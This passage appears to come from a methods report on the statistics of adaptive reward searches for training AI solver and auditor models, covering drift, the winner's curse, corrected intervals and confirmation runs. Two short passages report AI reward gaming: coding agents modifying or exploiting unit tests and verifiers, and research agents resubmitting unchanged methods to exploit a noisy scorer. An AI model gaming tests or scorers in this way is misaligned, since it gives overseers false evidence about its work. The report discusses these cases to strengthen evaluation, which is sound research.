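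Drift also limits how a researcher can create the comparison sequences. UCB picks the same profiles in every re-run as in the original, so the test can never detect an effect. Nair and Janson recover some power by shuffling the order of the rounds, but shuffling is valid only if a profile's results have the same distribution throughout. In a search with drift, the measurements have to stay in their original order.

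Shuffling can also test for drift itself. The researcher moves each measurement together with its profile and weights each new order by the chance that the controller would have produced it. If the original order looks unusual compared with the new ones, the results probably depend on time. In a reward search, this test could also detect carryover, so the researcher can't use it to distinguish a general improvement from the lasting effect of one profile.

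### Estimating effects while the models change

Bojinov and Shephard also offer a way to estimate the size of an effect without assuming that a profile has a fixed value. For each round, they keep the actual history and ask how the result would have differed under another treatment in that round alone. For profiles $a$ and $b$, averaging over $T$ rounds gives the target

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[Y_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-Y_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},b)\big].$$

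Inverse-probability weighting estimates one profile's effect relative to another's without bias, despite drift and carryover, if the controller gives each profile a known, positive probability of being picked in every round. This effect depends on the path the search took, so another search would estimate a somewhat different effect.

The estimate can be very noisy unless the researcher first subtracts a prediction from each measurement. Bojinov and Shephard suggest using the previous measurement as the prediction, because it follows the drift automatically. With eight equally likely profiles, 80 rounds and measurements near 0.25, the standard error of a comparison is about 0.11 without the subtraction. If each measurement usually differs from the previous one by about 0.02, the subtraction reduces the standard error to about 0.009.

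This target covers only a profile's immediate effect, so it would favour a profile that raises the score now and harms the models later. The researcher can estimate the delayed effect by comparing the measurements taken one round after each profile. If the search picks profiles at random with equal probabilities, simple averages of these next-round measurements are enough. A table of these averages would have been useful in the Princeton log and easy to add.

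### Designs that reduce the problem

A better design can remove much of the drift and carryover before the analysis begins.

| Design | What it handles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Branching from one checkpoint | Drift and earlier carryover | One round of training per profile at each checkpoint |
| Comparing within time blocks | Most of the drift | Little adaptation within a block |
| Washout before measuring | Carryover that fades | Fewer measurements |
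| Switchback | Drift, and carryover of limited length | Many unusable rounds with several profiles |
| Whole runs | Drift and carryover between profiles | A full training run per measurement |

Branching gives the cleanest comparison of the profiles' effects over the next round of training. The researcher saves the solver and auditor, makes eight copies of the pair, trains each copy for one round under a different profile and tests them all on the same problems. Every copy starts from the same weights, so drift and earlier carryover can't favour any profile. Doing this at ten checkpoints takes 80 rounds of training, or about 60 processor-hours at the Princeton rate, on top of the run that supplies the checkpoints. The copies can train in parallel.

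Branching also shows whether the best profile changes during training. If a strict profile wins at round 10 and a lenient one at round 60, no single ranking describes the whole run. But running a profile for one round from a checkpoint gives little evidence about the effect of using it for 80 rounds. Longer branches would give more, though they would take proportionally more compute.

Time blocks need fewer resources. In each block of eight rounds, the controller uses every profile once in random order, and the researcher compares profiles only within the block. With a steady rise of 0.3 over 80 rounds, divided into ten such blocks, drift typically creates a false gap of about 0.004 between two profiles, compared with 0.075 in the earlier example. The controller can still drop a profile between blocks. Robertson and colleagues report that analysing clinical trials by block can remove the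 extra false positives, though one simulation study found that it required more patients. Random order spreads carryover among the profiles but doesn't remove it.

Doctors use a washout period to let one drug leave the body before they test another. The equivalent in a reward search is to train under the new profile for a while before taking a measurement. If half of the old behaviour remains after each round, about 3% remains after five rounds. Waiting five rounds for each measurement would leave an 80-round search with only 16 measurements, or two per profile. No washout is long enough if an earlier profile's effect on the models is irreversible.

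Switchback experiments come from online businesses such as ride-hailing platforms, where a company can't easily give neighbouring customers different pricing rules, so it switches the whole market between rules at random times. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, work out the best switching times when a treatment's effects last a limited number of periods. As *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) explains, a single-unit experiment without carryover should draw a new treatment every period. If effects last $p$ periods, it should draw one every $p$ periods, with the first and last stretches twice as long.

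If carryover lasts two rounds in an 80-round switchback experiment, the researcher draws a profile in round 1, then every two rounds from round 5 to round 77. To compare the effects of using each profile continuously, the analysis uses only measurements from rounds whose profile was also used in the previous two rounds. For most rounds, this requires drawing the same profile twice in a row. The chance of doing so for a given profile is one in four with two profiles, but one in 64 with eight. Switchbacks are therefore much better suited to a final comparison of two profiles than to searching a whole library.

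*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) points out that the design minimizes worst-case variance, which may not be the best choice in typical conditions. The paper also describes designs with several units, each with its own random switches. In a reward search, these units would be parallel training runs. The length of the carryover is usually unknown, so Bojinov and colleagues provide a way to estimate it from data and study what happens when the assumed length is wrong.

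The option that takes the most processor time is to train a new pair of models from the start under each profile and count each run as one measurement. Nothing carries over between runs, and improvement within a run becomes part of the result. Nair and Janson do the same for reinforcement learning, treating a whole episode as a single time step so that the simpler tests apply again. One run for each of eight profiles would take about 480 processor-hours at the Princeton rate, and repeats to measure variation between runs would add to that. This is the only option that directly measures the value of using a profile throughout a run.

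## Naming a winner and estimating its value without overstatement

People who report a winning profile usually claim both that it is the best in the library and that its value is the one recorded in the log. Either claim can be true without the other. If all eight profiles are equally good, no amount of data will single out the best, but the researcher can still estimate their common value precisely. A few noisy measurements may be enough to identify a profile that is far ahead, though they leave its value uncertain.

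### The winner's curse

Suppose eight profiles are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Luck pushes some estimates up and others down, and the researcher names the highest. The highest of eight independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.42, so the winner's estimate is too high by

$$1.42\times0.05\approx0.071$$

on average. None of the eight estimates is biased on its own. The error comes from picking the highest, and statisticians call it the winner's curse.

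The usual 95% interval also covers the winner's true value too rarely. It misses whenever any of the eight estimates is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, so its coverage is about $0.975^8$, or 82%.

The overstatement shrinks when one profile is truly better than the others. In the table below, one profile has a higher true value than the other seven, which are tied, and every estimate again has a standard error of 0.05.

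| True lead of the best profile | Chance that it has the highest estimate | Average overstatement of the winner's value | Average loss from naming the wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No wrong choice | 0.071 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 39% | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| 0.10 | 71% | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.15 | 92% | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | 99% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The problem depends on the size of the lead relative to the noise. More data help with any fixed lead, but at any sample size the lead can be small enough that the problem remains.

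Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two versions of the winner's curse. The first is how far the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's own true value, which is what someone about to deploy the winner needs to know. The second is how far the estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option. The two differ by the loss from naming the wrong option. With a true lead of 0.10, the winner's estimate is on average 0.040 above the winner's own value, but only 0.011 above the best option's value.

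In the simulations, no single method was best for every purpose. Uncorrected averages worked best when the options differed a lot, but cross-fitting had the least bias when they were similar. Cross-fitting picks a winner on one part of the data, estimates its value on another, then swaps the parts and averages the estimates. Uncorrected averages were best for choosing an option, because they use all the data to find the leader. Corrections also tend to add noise, which can make it harder to show that a new option beats the current one.

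In a bandit search, the downward bias from adaptive sampling works against the winner's curse, but a researcher can't count on the two cancelling.

### Most pulled or highest estimate

A profile's estimate summarizes its measurements, while its pull count is the number of times the controller's rule chose it, including in early rounds when the controller had very little data. If one profile leads for 60 rounds and another overtakes it near the end, the first may have the most pulls and the second the highest estimate. In a long search with a clear best profile, plain Thompson sampling gives that profile nearly all the pulls, so the two criteria agree.

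Choosing the profile with the highest estimate also has a weakness, because that profile often has few measurements. Suppose eight profiles are equally good, and seven have ten measurements each while the eighth has only one. If those counts don't depend on the results, the eighth profile has the highest estimate about a third of the time, compared with one time in eight if all the counts were equal.

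A high pull count doesn't show that a profile is better. Under discounted Thompson sampling, the controller keeps returning to profiles it hasn't used recently, so a profile can gain pulls because it was neglected. At the end of the Princeton run, the profile with the lowest estimate had the highest chance of being picked next. A profile that was truly better by 0.05 would have gained only about two extra pulls in 80 rounds, so the counts in that log, where three profiles tied for the most pulls, could hardly have identified a winner.

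### How selection inflates AI results

The 64 solver-auditor pairings that Agarwal and colleagues scored contain a small example of the winner's curse. It appears among the five solvers from round 33 onwards and the six auditors from round 22 onwards, a subset that leaves out the rapid early improvement. The best-looking auditor for each solver scored 0.026 above the average of the six with that solver, but 0.007 below average with the other four solvers.

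The advantage disappeared in new pairings. Some auditors may suit particular solvers, but chance is enough to explain the result. Noise of about 0.02 per score would produce a lead this large among six equally good auditors. The auditor from the best pair overall scored 0.009 below average with the other four solvers.

The same thing can happen on public leaderboards if developers test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. With ten equally good versions, the published score is about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the developer tried. Readers of a reward search need the same information, so researchers should report every profile and run, including abandoned ones.

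### New measurements for the chosen profile

The simplest correction is to choose the winner with one set of measurements and estimate its value with a new set. The new measurements played no part in the choice, so their average isn't subject to the winner's curse. This method doesn't require a model of how the researcher chose the winner.

Setting data aside to estimate the winner's value can make the choice of winner worse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated a trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 American sites. Choosing the best site with half the data instead of all of it lowered the average benefit at the chosen site by more than a quarter. A researcher who can take additional measurements avoids this loss by using all the original data to make the choice.

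When an adaptive search runs in batches, the last batch can serve as the new data. An interval computed from that batch alone is valid if the researcher decides when to stop and which option to evaluate before the batch begins, even if the researcher chooses on a hunch. In *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, Chen and Andrews (2023) prove that no other interval does better if it has to stay valid for every possible way of choosing.

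In an 80-round search, researchers could name a winner after round 64 and use the last 16 rounds to compare it with the default. They would take eight new measurements of each profile, in random order. If the models carry their weights from one round to the next, these measurements describe the effect of training with a profile for one round at that stage, not the effect of using it throughout.

Chen and Andrews also show how to get more information from earlier batches when the controller responds only to differences between options, so that adding the same amount to every past measurement would leave its choices unchanged. The discounted Thompson controller meets this condition after its warm start. The earlier batches then supply one extra number, which describes how high the options scored in general. That number improves the estimate if the options' values are constant, but in a reward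 search with drift it would mix the models' old performance into an estimate of their current performance.

### Intervals that allow for the choice

When new data aren't available, the researcher can use wider intervals. Simultaneous intervals have a 95% chance of covering all eight true values, so the interval for the chosen profile has at least a 95% chance of covering its true value, however the researcher chose it. With eight independent estimates, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.73, which makes the intervals 39% wider. A Bonferroni correction, which gives each interval an error rate of $0.05/8$, uses almost the same multiplier and works even if the errors are correlated.

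This is wasteful when some profiles are too far behind to have won by luck. The zoom correction, from Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, concentrates the protection on the serious contenders. Let $\hat\Delta_j$ be how far profile $j$'s estimate trails the winner's, and let $S(r)$ be an upper limit on the chance that an estimate is off by more than $r$. In the version that allows any correlation between the errors, the interval extends below the winner's estimate by the distance $r$ that solves

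$$\alpha=\sum_j S\!\left(\max\Big\{r,\frac{\hat\Delta_j-r}{3}\Big\}\right).$$

A profile that trails the best by a lot adds almost nothing to the sum, so $r$ can be smaller. With a clear winner, the interval shrinks towards the ordinary one. If all the profiles are close, every term equals $S(r)$ and the result is the Bonferroni interval. With eight profiles and a standard error of 0.05, the lower end improves only if the worst estimate trails the best by more than 0.55. If the profiles are as closely matched as those in the Princeton library, the zoom correction would probably gain nothing.

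Conditional intervals account for the fact that this profile won. Its estimate must have been above the runner-up's, so Andrews and colleagues replace the normal distribution with one cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The interval contains every true value for which the observed estimate would be unsurprising under this truncated distribution. The corrected estimate is the value that would put the observed estimate at the distribution's median, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

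Conditional intervals can become very wide after a narrow win. The hybrid method limits their width by first computing a 99.5% simultaneous interval and then applying the conditional method within it. The table shows 95% intervals for a winner with an estimate of 0.30, when all eight estimates have a standard error of 0.05 and none trails the winner by more than 0.25.

| Method | Runner-up at 0.29 | Runner-up at 0.20 |
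|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Simultaneous | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| Zoom correction | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| Conditional | -0.62 to 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| Hybrid | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.40 |

The conditional estimate falls from almost 0.30 to about 0.14 as the runner-up rises from 0.20 to 0.29. After a close win, the truncated distribution provides little information about the true value, so the correction can be far too large in a single case even though it is right on average.

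Conditional intervals offer a stronger guarantee than hybrid, simultaneous or zoom intervals. For example, among all the searches in which the strict profile wins, 95% of the conditional intervals would contain its true value. The other three methods are guaranteed to be right 95% of the time only on average over all possible winners. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless someone needs the stronger guarantee. When they applied the methods to American neighbourhoods chosen for high economic mobility, the average interval was 1.13 percentile points wide with the ordinary method, 3.58 with the hybrid and 21.46 with the conditional.

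The job training trial shows that a winner can disappoint for reasons other than the winner's curse. The best site, in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites found an effect of -$1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, ordinary 95% intervals for the best site contained its true effect only about 80% of the time. But San Jose's lead was so large that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Something other than selection, such as San Jose's close ties to local employers, must explain most of the gap.

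Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, shorten conditional intervals by adding randomness to the choice itself. Their method picks profile $j$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_j}{\tau\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is roughly the standard deviation of the estimates across profiles and $\tau$ controls the amount of randomness. A profile just behind the leader now has a real chance of being chosen, so there is no sharp cutoff at the runner-up's estimate and the interval is much more stable. The researcher decides how much estimated value to risk. With eight profiles, setting $\tau=0.24$ keeps the average sacrifice below half of $\sigma$.

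In an example with normally distributed data, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as this method's intervals. The method's intervals were also shorter than those from the zoom correction, which did not provide the conditional guarantee. Some researchers may still dislike that the method occasionally passes over the leader on purpose, though this loses little when the leading profiles are nearly tied.

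### Shrinking the estimates

Another approach pulls every estimate towards the average of the whole library. If $\bar\mu$ is that average, $s_a$ the standard error for profile $a$, and $\omega$ the standard deviation of the profiles' true values, the adjusted estimate is

$$\tilde\mu_a=\bar\mu+\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+s_a^2}\,(\hat\mu_a-\bar\mu).$$

The researcher can estimate $\omega^2$ by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates. Suppose the eight estimates have a standard deviation of 0.06 and standard errors of 0.05. Then $\omega^2=0.0036-0.0025=0.0011$, and the adjustment shrinks each profile's distance from the average to 31% of its estimated size. A winner estimated at 0.09 above the average would have an adjusted lead of about 0.03.

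Shrinkage also helps when pull counts are unequal. If those standard errors come from ten measurements each, a profile with one measurement has a standard error of 0.16 and keeps 4% of its distance, so a lucky early result is unlikely to make it the winner.

*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) applies Bayesian estimates, which usually shrink in this way, to the total measured benefit of the features a company launches. It finds that the overstatement disappears if the assumed distribution of true benefits is correct, but this condition is hard to meet. When Andrews and colleagues tested intervals based on a normal distribution of neighbourhood effects, coverage ranged from 1% to over 80% across American cities. They also expected 13 training sites to be too few to estimate the distribution well, and a library of eight profiles provides even less information.

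### What survives adaptive sampling

Most research on winners assumes that the researcher fixed the number of measurements in advance. The conditional and hybrid methods also assume that the estimates are approximately normal. *Asymptotic Representations for Sequential Decisions, Adaptive Experiments, and Batched Bandits* (2023) points out that this second assumption can fail under standard bandit algorithms when options are tied, which is also when the winner's curse is worst.

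| Correction | When it remains valid after an adaptive search |
|---|---|
| New measurements | Whenever the researcher chose the winner before collecting them |
| Simultaneous intervals | If each profile's own interval is valid under adaptive sampling |
| Zoom correction | If the limit on each estimate's error holds under adaptive sampling |
| Conditional, hybrid and randomized methods | Only if the estimates are close to normal, as under a stable controller in a long search |
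| Shrinkage | If the assumed distributions of true values and noise are right |

Simultaneous intervals are the easiest to adapt. A researcher can use Robbins's confidence sequence, which holds at any number of pulls, and reduce its error rate from 5% to $5\%/8$ for each of the eight profiles. After ten pulls, the interval extends 1.17 times the noise limit on each side, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary interval. It covers the winner's value with at least 95% probability, however the controller allocated the pulls and however the researcher chose the winner.

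Shrinkage still works under adaptive search because the controller's choices depend only on data the researcher already has. Given those data, the probability of each choice doesn't depend on the true values, so the choices provide no further information about them. But the adjusted estimates depend on the assumed distributions, and their intervals aren't guaranteed to have 95% coverage for any particular set of true values.

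Chen and Andrews provide a conditional method for batched searches under some rules, such as epsilon-greedy, in which the choices depend only on which average is higher. Thompson sampling leaves less information for inference, because one can work out all the differences between the averages in earlier batches from its probabilities. None of these methods removes drift or carryover, so the researcher has to deal with those first.

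### Reporting a tie

When several profiles could be the best, it is more accurate to report a set of profiles than a single winner. If the eight estimates are independent and normal with the same standard error $s$, the set of all profiles within $3.31s$ of the highest estimate has at least a 95% chance of including the best one. With a standard error of 0.05, that set includes every profile within 0.165 of the highest estimate. The Princeton estimates span only 0.0174, so all eight profiles stay in the set if their standard errors are equal and above about 0.005.

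Zrnic and Fithian construct such sets without assuming independence and apply them to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. When models were compared by their share of wins, the zoom correction left six that could be the best, while a full simultaneous correction left nine. One of the six was an early version of GPT-3.5, probably because win rate doesn't account for the strength of a model's opponents. With Bradley-Terry scores, which do, only one model remained, an updated version of GPT-4o.

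Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers* that estimates for low-ranked options tend to be too low. A researcher who publishes all eight estimates should therefore correct all of them, not just the winner's, and be careful about discarding the lowest-ranked profile because of its low score.

A tie is harmless if the remaining differences are too small to matter. To check this, the researcher sets an indifference margin before the search, such as 0.02 in the principal's value, and then bounds how far the chosen profile could fall below the best one. Under the same assumptions as before, the loss from choosing the leader is at most $3.31s$ minus its lead over the runner-up, with 95% confidence. If $s$ is 0.05 and the lead is 0.02, the loss could be as large as 0.145, so the researcher cannot conclude that it is within the 0.02 margin. If the leaders were exactly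 tied, reaching that margin would take about 70 times as many measurements.

Failing to find a difference between two profiles is much weaker evidence that they are similar in value than showing that any difference is small. Once researchers have shown that any difference is small, they can choose on other grounds, such as keeping the default or preferring the profile with fewer silent failures. The margin that defines "small" covers only the principal's value, and two profiles with the same value can still produce models that behave quite differently.

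### When the winner exploits the evaluator

A profile can also win because the evaluator makes mistakes in its favour. For example, a test suite may accept some wrong programs, and one profile may train the solver to write more of them. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which coding agents exploited or modified unit tests to earn reward and models learned to exploit trained verifiers. More samples from the same evaluator reduce random noise but don't remove these mistakes. Suppose the true values of eight profiles and the evaluator's errors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even with unlimited samples, the winner's score would be about 0.05 too high on average, because choosing the highest score selects for favourable errors as well as quality. New measurements, wider intervals and repeated training runs don't correct this if they rely on the same evaluator.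 The researcher needs a second evaluator that makes different mistakes and isn't used in the search, such as independently written tests or a careful human review of a sample of answers.

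## Confirming the result with fresh training runs

The Princeton experiment had one training run per method, and even a flawless evaluation of those models can't show how other runs would turn out. A claim about a reward design covers the models that training with it again would produce. To test that claim, a researcher has to freeze the design after the search, train new models under it with new random seeds, and compare them with new models from other methods.

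### What new test problems can show

The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so a search that selects it needs a separate test of its result. Some AI agents have tried to exploit this noise. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes agents that searched for training methods to fix alignment failures. The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating. One common form of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that a noisy scorer would rate it higher. Anthropic divides the benchmarks for this kind of search into three groups, one for improving the methods, one held out, and one for general capability.

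New problems also show whether a model has adapted to the old ones. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published reasoning models under identical conditions. Reinforcement learning had raised several models' scores on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American maths competition, but much less on the 2025 problems.

However, the error bars from such a test reflect only the uncertainty from sampling problems. On 400 LiveCodeBench problems, the final Thompson solver hallucinated on 56.75% and the fixed-binary solver on 84%. If the problems are a random sample, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 21 to 33 percentage points, so these two solvers would almost certainly differ on more problems of the same kind. The interval does not account for how a second Thompson run might turn out, since that run would use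 a different sequence of profiles and end with different weights.

That is enough for someone who only wants to deploy this particular solver. For a claim about the reward design, a run's score has two sources of error. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $e$ the error from testing on a limited number of problems. If each of $n$ runs faces its own test problems, their average has a standard error of

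$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+e^2}{n}}.$$

With $s=0.05$ and $e=0.02$, an estimate from one run has a standard error of 0.054. Using four times as many test problems reduces it only to 0.051, whereas averaging four runs reduces it to 0.027.

### How much repeated runs differ

A training seed affects the model itself, while an evaluation seed determines only which answers a finished model samples. In the GRPO runs of *WinDOM* (2026), which train models to find items on a computer screen, the training seed selects the prompts, sets their order and controls the answers that the model samples while learning.

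Changing the evaluation seed can move scores a lot on small benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each and found variation of 5 to 15 percentage points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks. With ten, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from, although Open-RS1's developers had reported large gains. But all ten evaluations use the same trained model, so they don't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

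Repeating the training can produce even larger unexpected changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The repeats invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the variation may differ under reinforcement learning.

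The three scores look more like the result of an occasional failed run than of noise spread evenly across runs. A reward search could have the same problem if, in some runs, the auditor stops writing tests or the solver abstains almost every time. If each run has a one-in-three chance of failing, a set of three runs will include no failures about 30% of the time.

Other recent work, mostly on reinforcement learning, found smaller variation. *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents, reports standard deviations below 1.6 points over three seeds for its main reinforcement-learning results. In *PRISM* (2026), which trains models to design teams of agents, most standard deviations were below 0.6 points and the largest was 1.94. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which has AI agents improve a small language model, reports standard deviations of mostly 1 to 3 points, but 6.9 for one agent's results on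 code. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026), a game-playing experiment, separates the two sources of error. Limited testing gave each model's score a standard error of about 0.19, while the standard deviation across seeds was 0.57.

These figures differ more than tenfold, so a researcher can't reuse $s$ from someone else's experiment. When repeating every method takes too much compute, a researcher can repeat only the main one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses three independent runs of its main recipe to set the error margin for its other comparisons. This works only if all methods vary by similar amounts between runs. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.001 under one fine-tuning method and 0.016 under another.

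That work also points out that repeated runs starting from a shared, partly trained model leave out the variation from earlier stages. Repeats of the Thompson search should similarly start from round 1, because branching several runs from round 40 would hide the effect of differences in the controller's early choices.

### Which runs to compare

Every run should start from the same checkpoint and train for the same number of steps. Each comparison below isolates a different explanation for a good result.

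| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Winner held fixed, against the default | The search found a better profile |
| Winner held fixed, against a tuned fixed profile | The bandit found a better profile than ordinary tuning did |
| Average profile, against the default | The library's blended rewards are better |
| Random rotation, against the average profile | Switching helps |
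| Fresh controller run, against random rotation | Using the results helps |
| Replayed schedule, against random rotation | The recorded sequence is better than a random one |
| Fresh controller run, against a replayed schedule | Reacting to the current models helps |
| Fresh controller run, against a tuned fixed profile | The search is worth using |

Random rotation should pick each profile as often overall as the controller did, in rounds of the same length. Otherwise the comparison mixes the benefit of using results to choose profiles with the benefit of running certain profiles more often.

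Replaying one recorded schedule tests only that schedule. If the researcher runs the controller several times anyway, they can replay each run's schedule with a different seed, which psychologists call a yoked control. The two sets of runs then use the same schedules, but only the original runs had their profiles chosen in response to the model being trained.

At the Princeton rate, a controller run, which both searches and trains, takes about 60 processor-hours. Training a new pair of models with the winning profile held fixed takes another 60. For a fair comparison, the tuned fixed profile needs the same total. It could use the first 60 hours to train a fresh pair under each of eight profiles for ten rounds, and the rest to train under the best profile for the full 80 rounds. Ten rounds may not predict the results of 80 well, but the bandit's estimates, with about ten pulls per profile,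 have a similar weakness.

The overall pattern then supports one claim or another.

| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The controller beats random rotation, and rotation is about equal to the average profile | Adaptation helps |
| The controller and random rotation are about equal, and both beat the average and the best fixed profile | Variety helps |
| The winner held fixed beats the default and the average, and at least matches the controller | One profile is better |
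| The average, random rotation and the controller are about equal, and all beat the default | The library's rewards are better, without any need for a search |
| The replay matches the controller, and both beat random rotation | The sequence helps, without any need to react |
| No method beats the default | The original advantage was probably luck |

Several claims can hold together. If the controller beats rotation and rotation beats the average profile, both adaptation and variety help.

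Two methods are "about equal" here if their difference lies within an indifference margin set beforehand. If the methods are truly equal and the margin is as large as $s$, an 80% chance of showing that they are about equal takes about 17 runs per method.

### How many runs each method needs

For a comparison of two methods with equal spread $s$ and a true difference $d$, the standard approximation is

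$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs per method. The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $s=0.05$, a difference of 0.05 needs about 16 runs per method, and a difference of 0.10 needs about four.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, uses the same formula with a spread of 0.05. The formula gives about 44 runs for a difference of 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs required, so small improvements take a great many runs to confirm.

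The formula treats $s$ as known, which is too optimistic when $s$ must be estimated from the same few runs. With four runs per method, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 is actually about 65%, and reaching 80% takes six runs per method. For a difference of 0.05, the correction adds only one run per method, for a total of 17. At 60 processor-hours per run, 17 runs of each of two methods take 2,040 processor-hours.

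The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and nobody has published the between-run spread for the Princeton setup. The value has to be the standard deviation across independent training runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the error from a limited test set.

A small pilot gives only a very rough estimate of $s$. After three runs, a 95% interval for the true spread extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it, if scores are normally distributed. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate of 4.4 points, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Because the formula squares $s$, it might give 16 runs when the number needed is as low as four or above 600. With ten runs, the interval narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Pooling runs from several methods also helps if their spreads are similar.

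The number of runs needed also depends on which outcome is measured. *QLPO* (2026) compares a method for shortening a model's reasoning with ordinary GRPO over three seeds. On the larger model, accuracy was 69.0% with the method and 68.7% with GRPO, and average length was 6,753 and 9,256 tokens. Given the reported spreads, the formula gives about 36 runs per method to confirm the difference in accuracy, but only three to confirm the difference in length.

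A large effect like the one in the Princeton paper might also take few runs to confirm. The hallucination rates of the Thompson and fixed-default runs differed by 0.312. For noise to produce a gap that large in 5% of comparisons between single runs, $s$ would have to be about 0.11. The three static runs finished within 0.024 of each other, which suggests that static runs vary much less than that. Thompson runs may vary more because each one follows its own sequence of profiles. Even with $s=0.10$, three new runs of each method would have about an 80% chance of confirming a gap this large. The difference between the controller and random rotation could be much smaller, and confirming it would then take many more runs.

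Testing several claims increases the chance of a false positive. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons raises the number of runs needed from 16 to about 21. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% without more runs by fixing the order of the comparisons in advance and stopping at the first one that isn't significant. For example, the order could be controller against tuned profile, then controller against rotation, then rotation against average.

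Reducing $s$ can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that a setup with 4-bit numbers had about a third of the spread of the usual 16-bit setup, which cut the required runs from 56 to about seven. But Verma had to retract an earlier claim that the two setups produced equally good models. Results from a setup with less spread may not apply to the one a developer plans to use.

### Pairing runs by seed

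Some of the variation between runs may affect two methods in the same way. To remove it, a researcher can train the methods in pairs that share a seed, the order of training problems and the test problems, then analyse the difference within each pair. If the correlation between paired scores is $\rho$, the required number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2\,(1-\rho)}{d^2}.$$

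A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) shows how much pairing runs by seed can help. It compares GRPO with a modified version on the same three seeds, and the gains for the smaller model were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Each method's scores varied more across seeds than these gains did, with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points. Pairing the runs, rather than treating them as unrelated, narrows the 95% interval for the average gain from about ±1.2 points to about ±0.4.

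Such a high correlation is not guaranteed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss of small language models varied with different sources of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied, so fixing one source removed little of the variation. In reinforcement learning, two runs with different rewards also soon begin to sample different answers, even with the same seed.

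The researcher should therefore measure the correlation in a pilot before reducing the number of runs. If the paired runs are uncorrelated, pairing barely widens the confidence interval in a large experiment, but widens it considerably in a very small one. With three pairs, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30, compared with 2.78 for two unpaired groups of three.

### Dividing the budget between search and confirmation

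The training runs used to choose a reward design can't also confirm its performance, because the winner's curse would inflate the result. If the total number of runs is fixed, a more careful search leaves fewer runs for confirmation and makes it less reliable.

Suppose a researcher has a budget of 48 full runs and eight profiles, including the default. One profile is better than each of the others by 0.05, and $s$ is also 0.05. The search gives each profile the same number of runs, and the confirmation compares the apparent winner with the default in new runs.

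| Search runs per profile | Confirmation runs per method | Chance of picking the best profile | Chance of confirming it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 39% | 87% | 34% |
| 2 | 16 | 52% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 12 | 63% | 65% | 41% |
| 4 | 8 | 71% | 46% | 33% |

The best plans spend between a third and a half of the budget on the search, and the exact share within that range makes little difference. Even these plans fail more often than they succeed. If the lead were 0.10 instead, splitting the budget evenly would succeed about 95% of the time.

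A search that carries its weights forward, like Princeton's, takes only one run, so almost the whole budget can go to confirmation. But drift and carryover make its ranking of profiles less reliable, and more confirmation runs can't correct a poor choice. One remedy is to confirm two or three leading profiles. The researcher should also fix the number of confirmation runs in advance, since adding runs until the result looks significant raises the false positive rate.

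### Choosing the outcome measure beforehand

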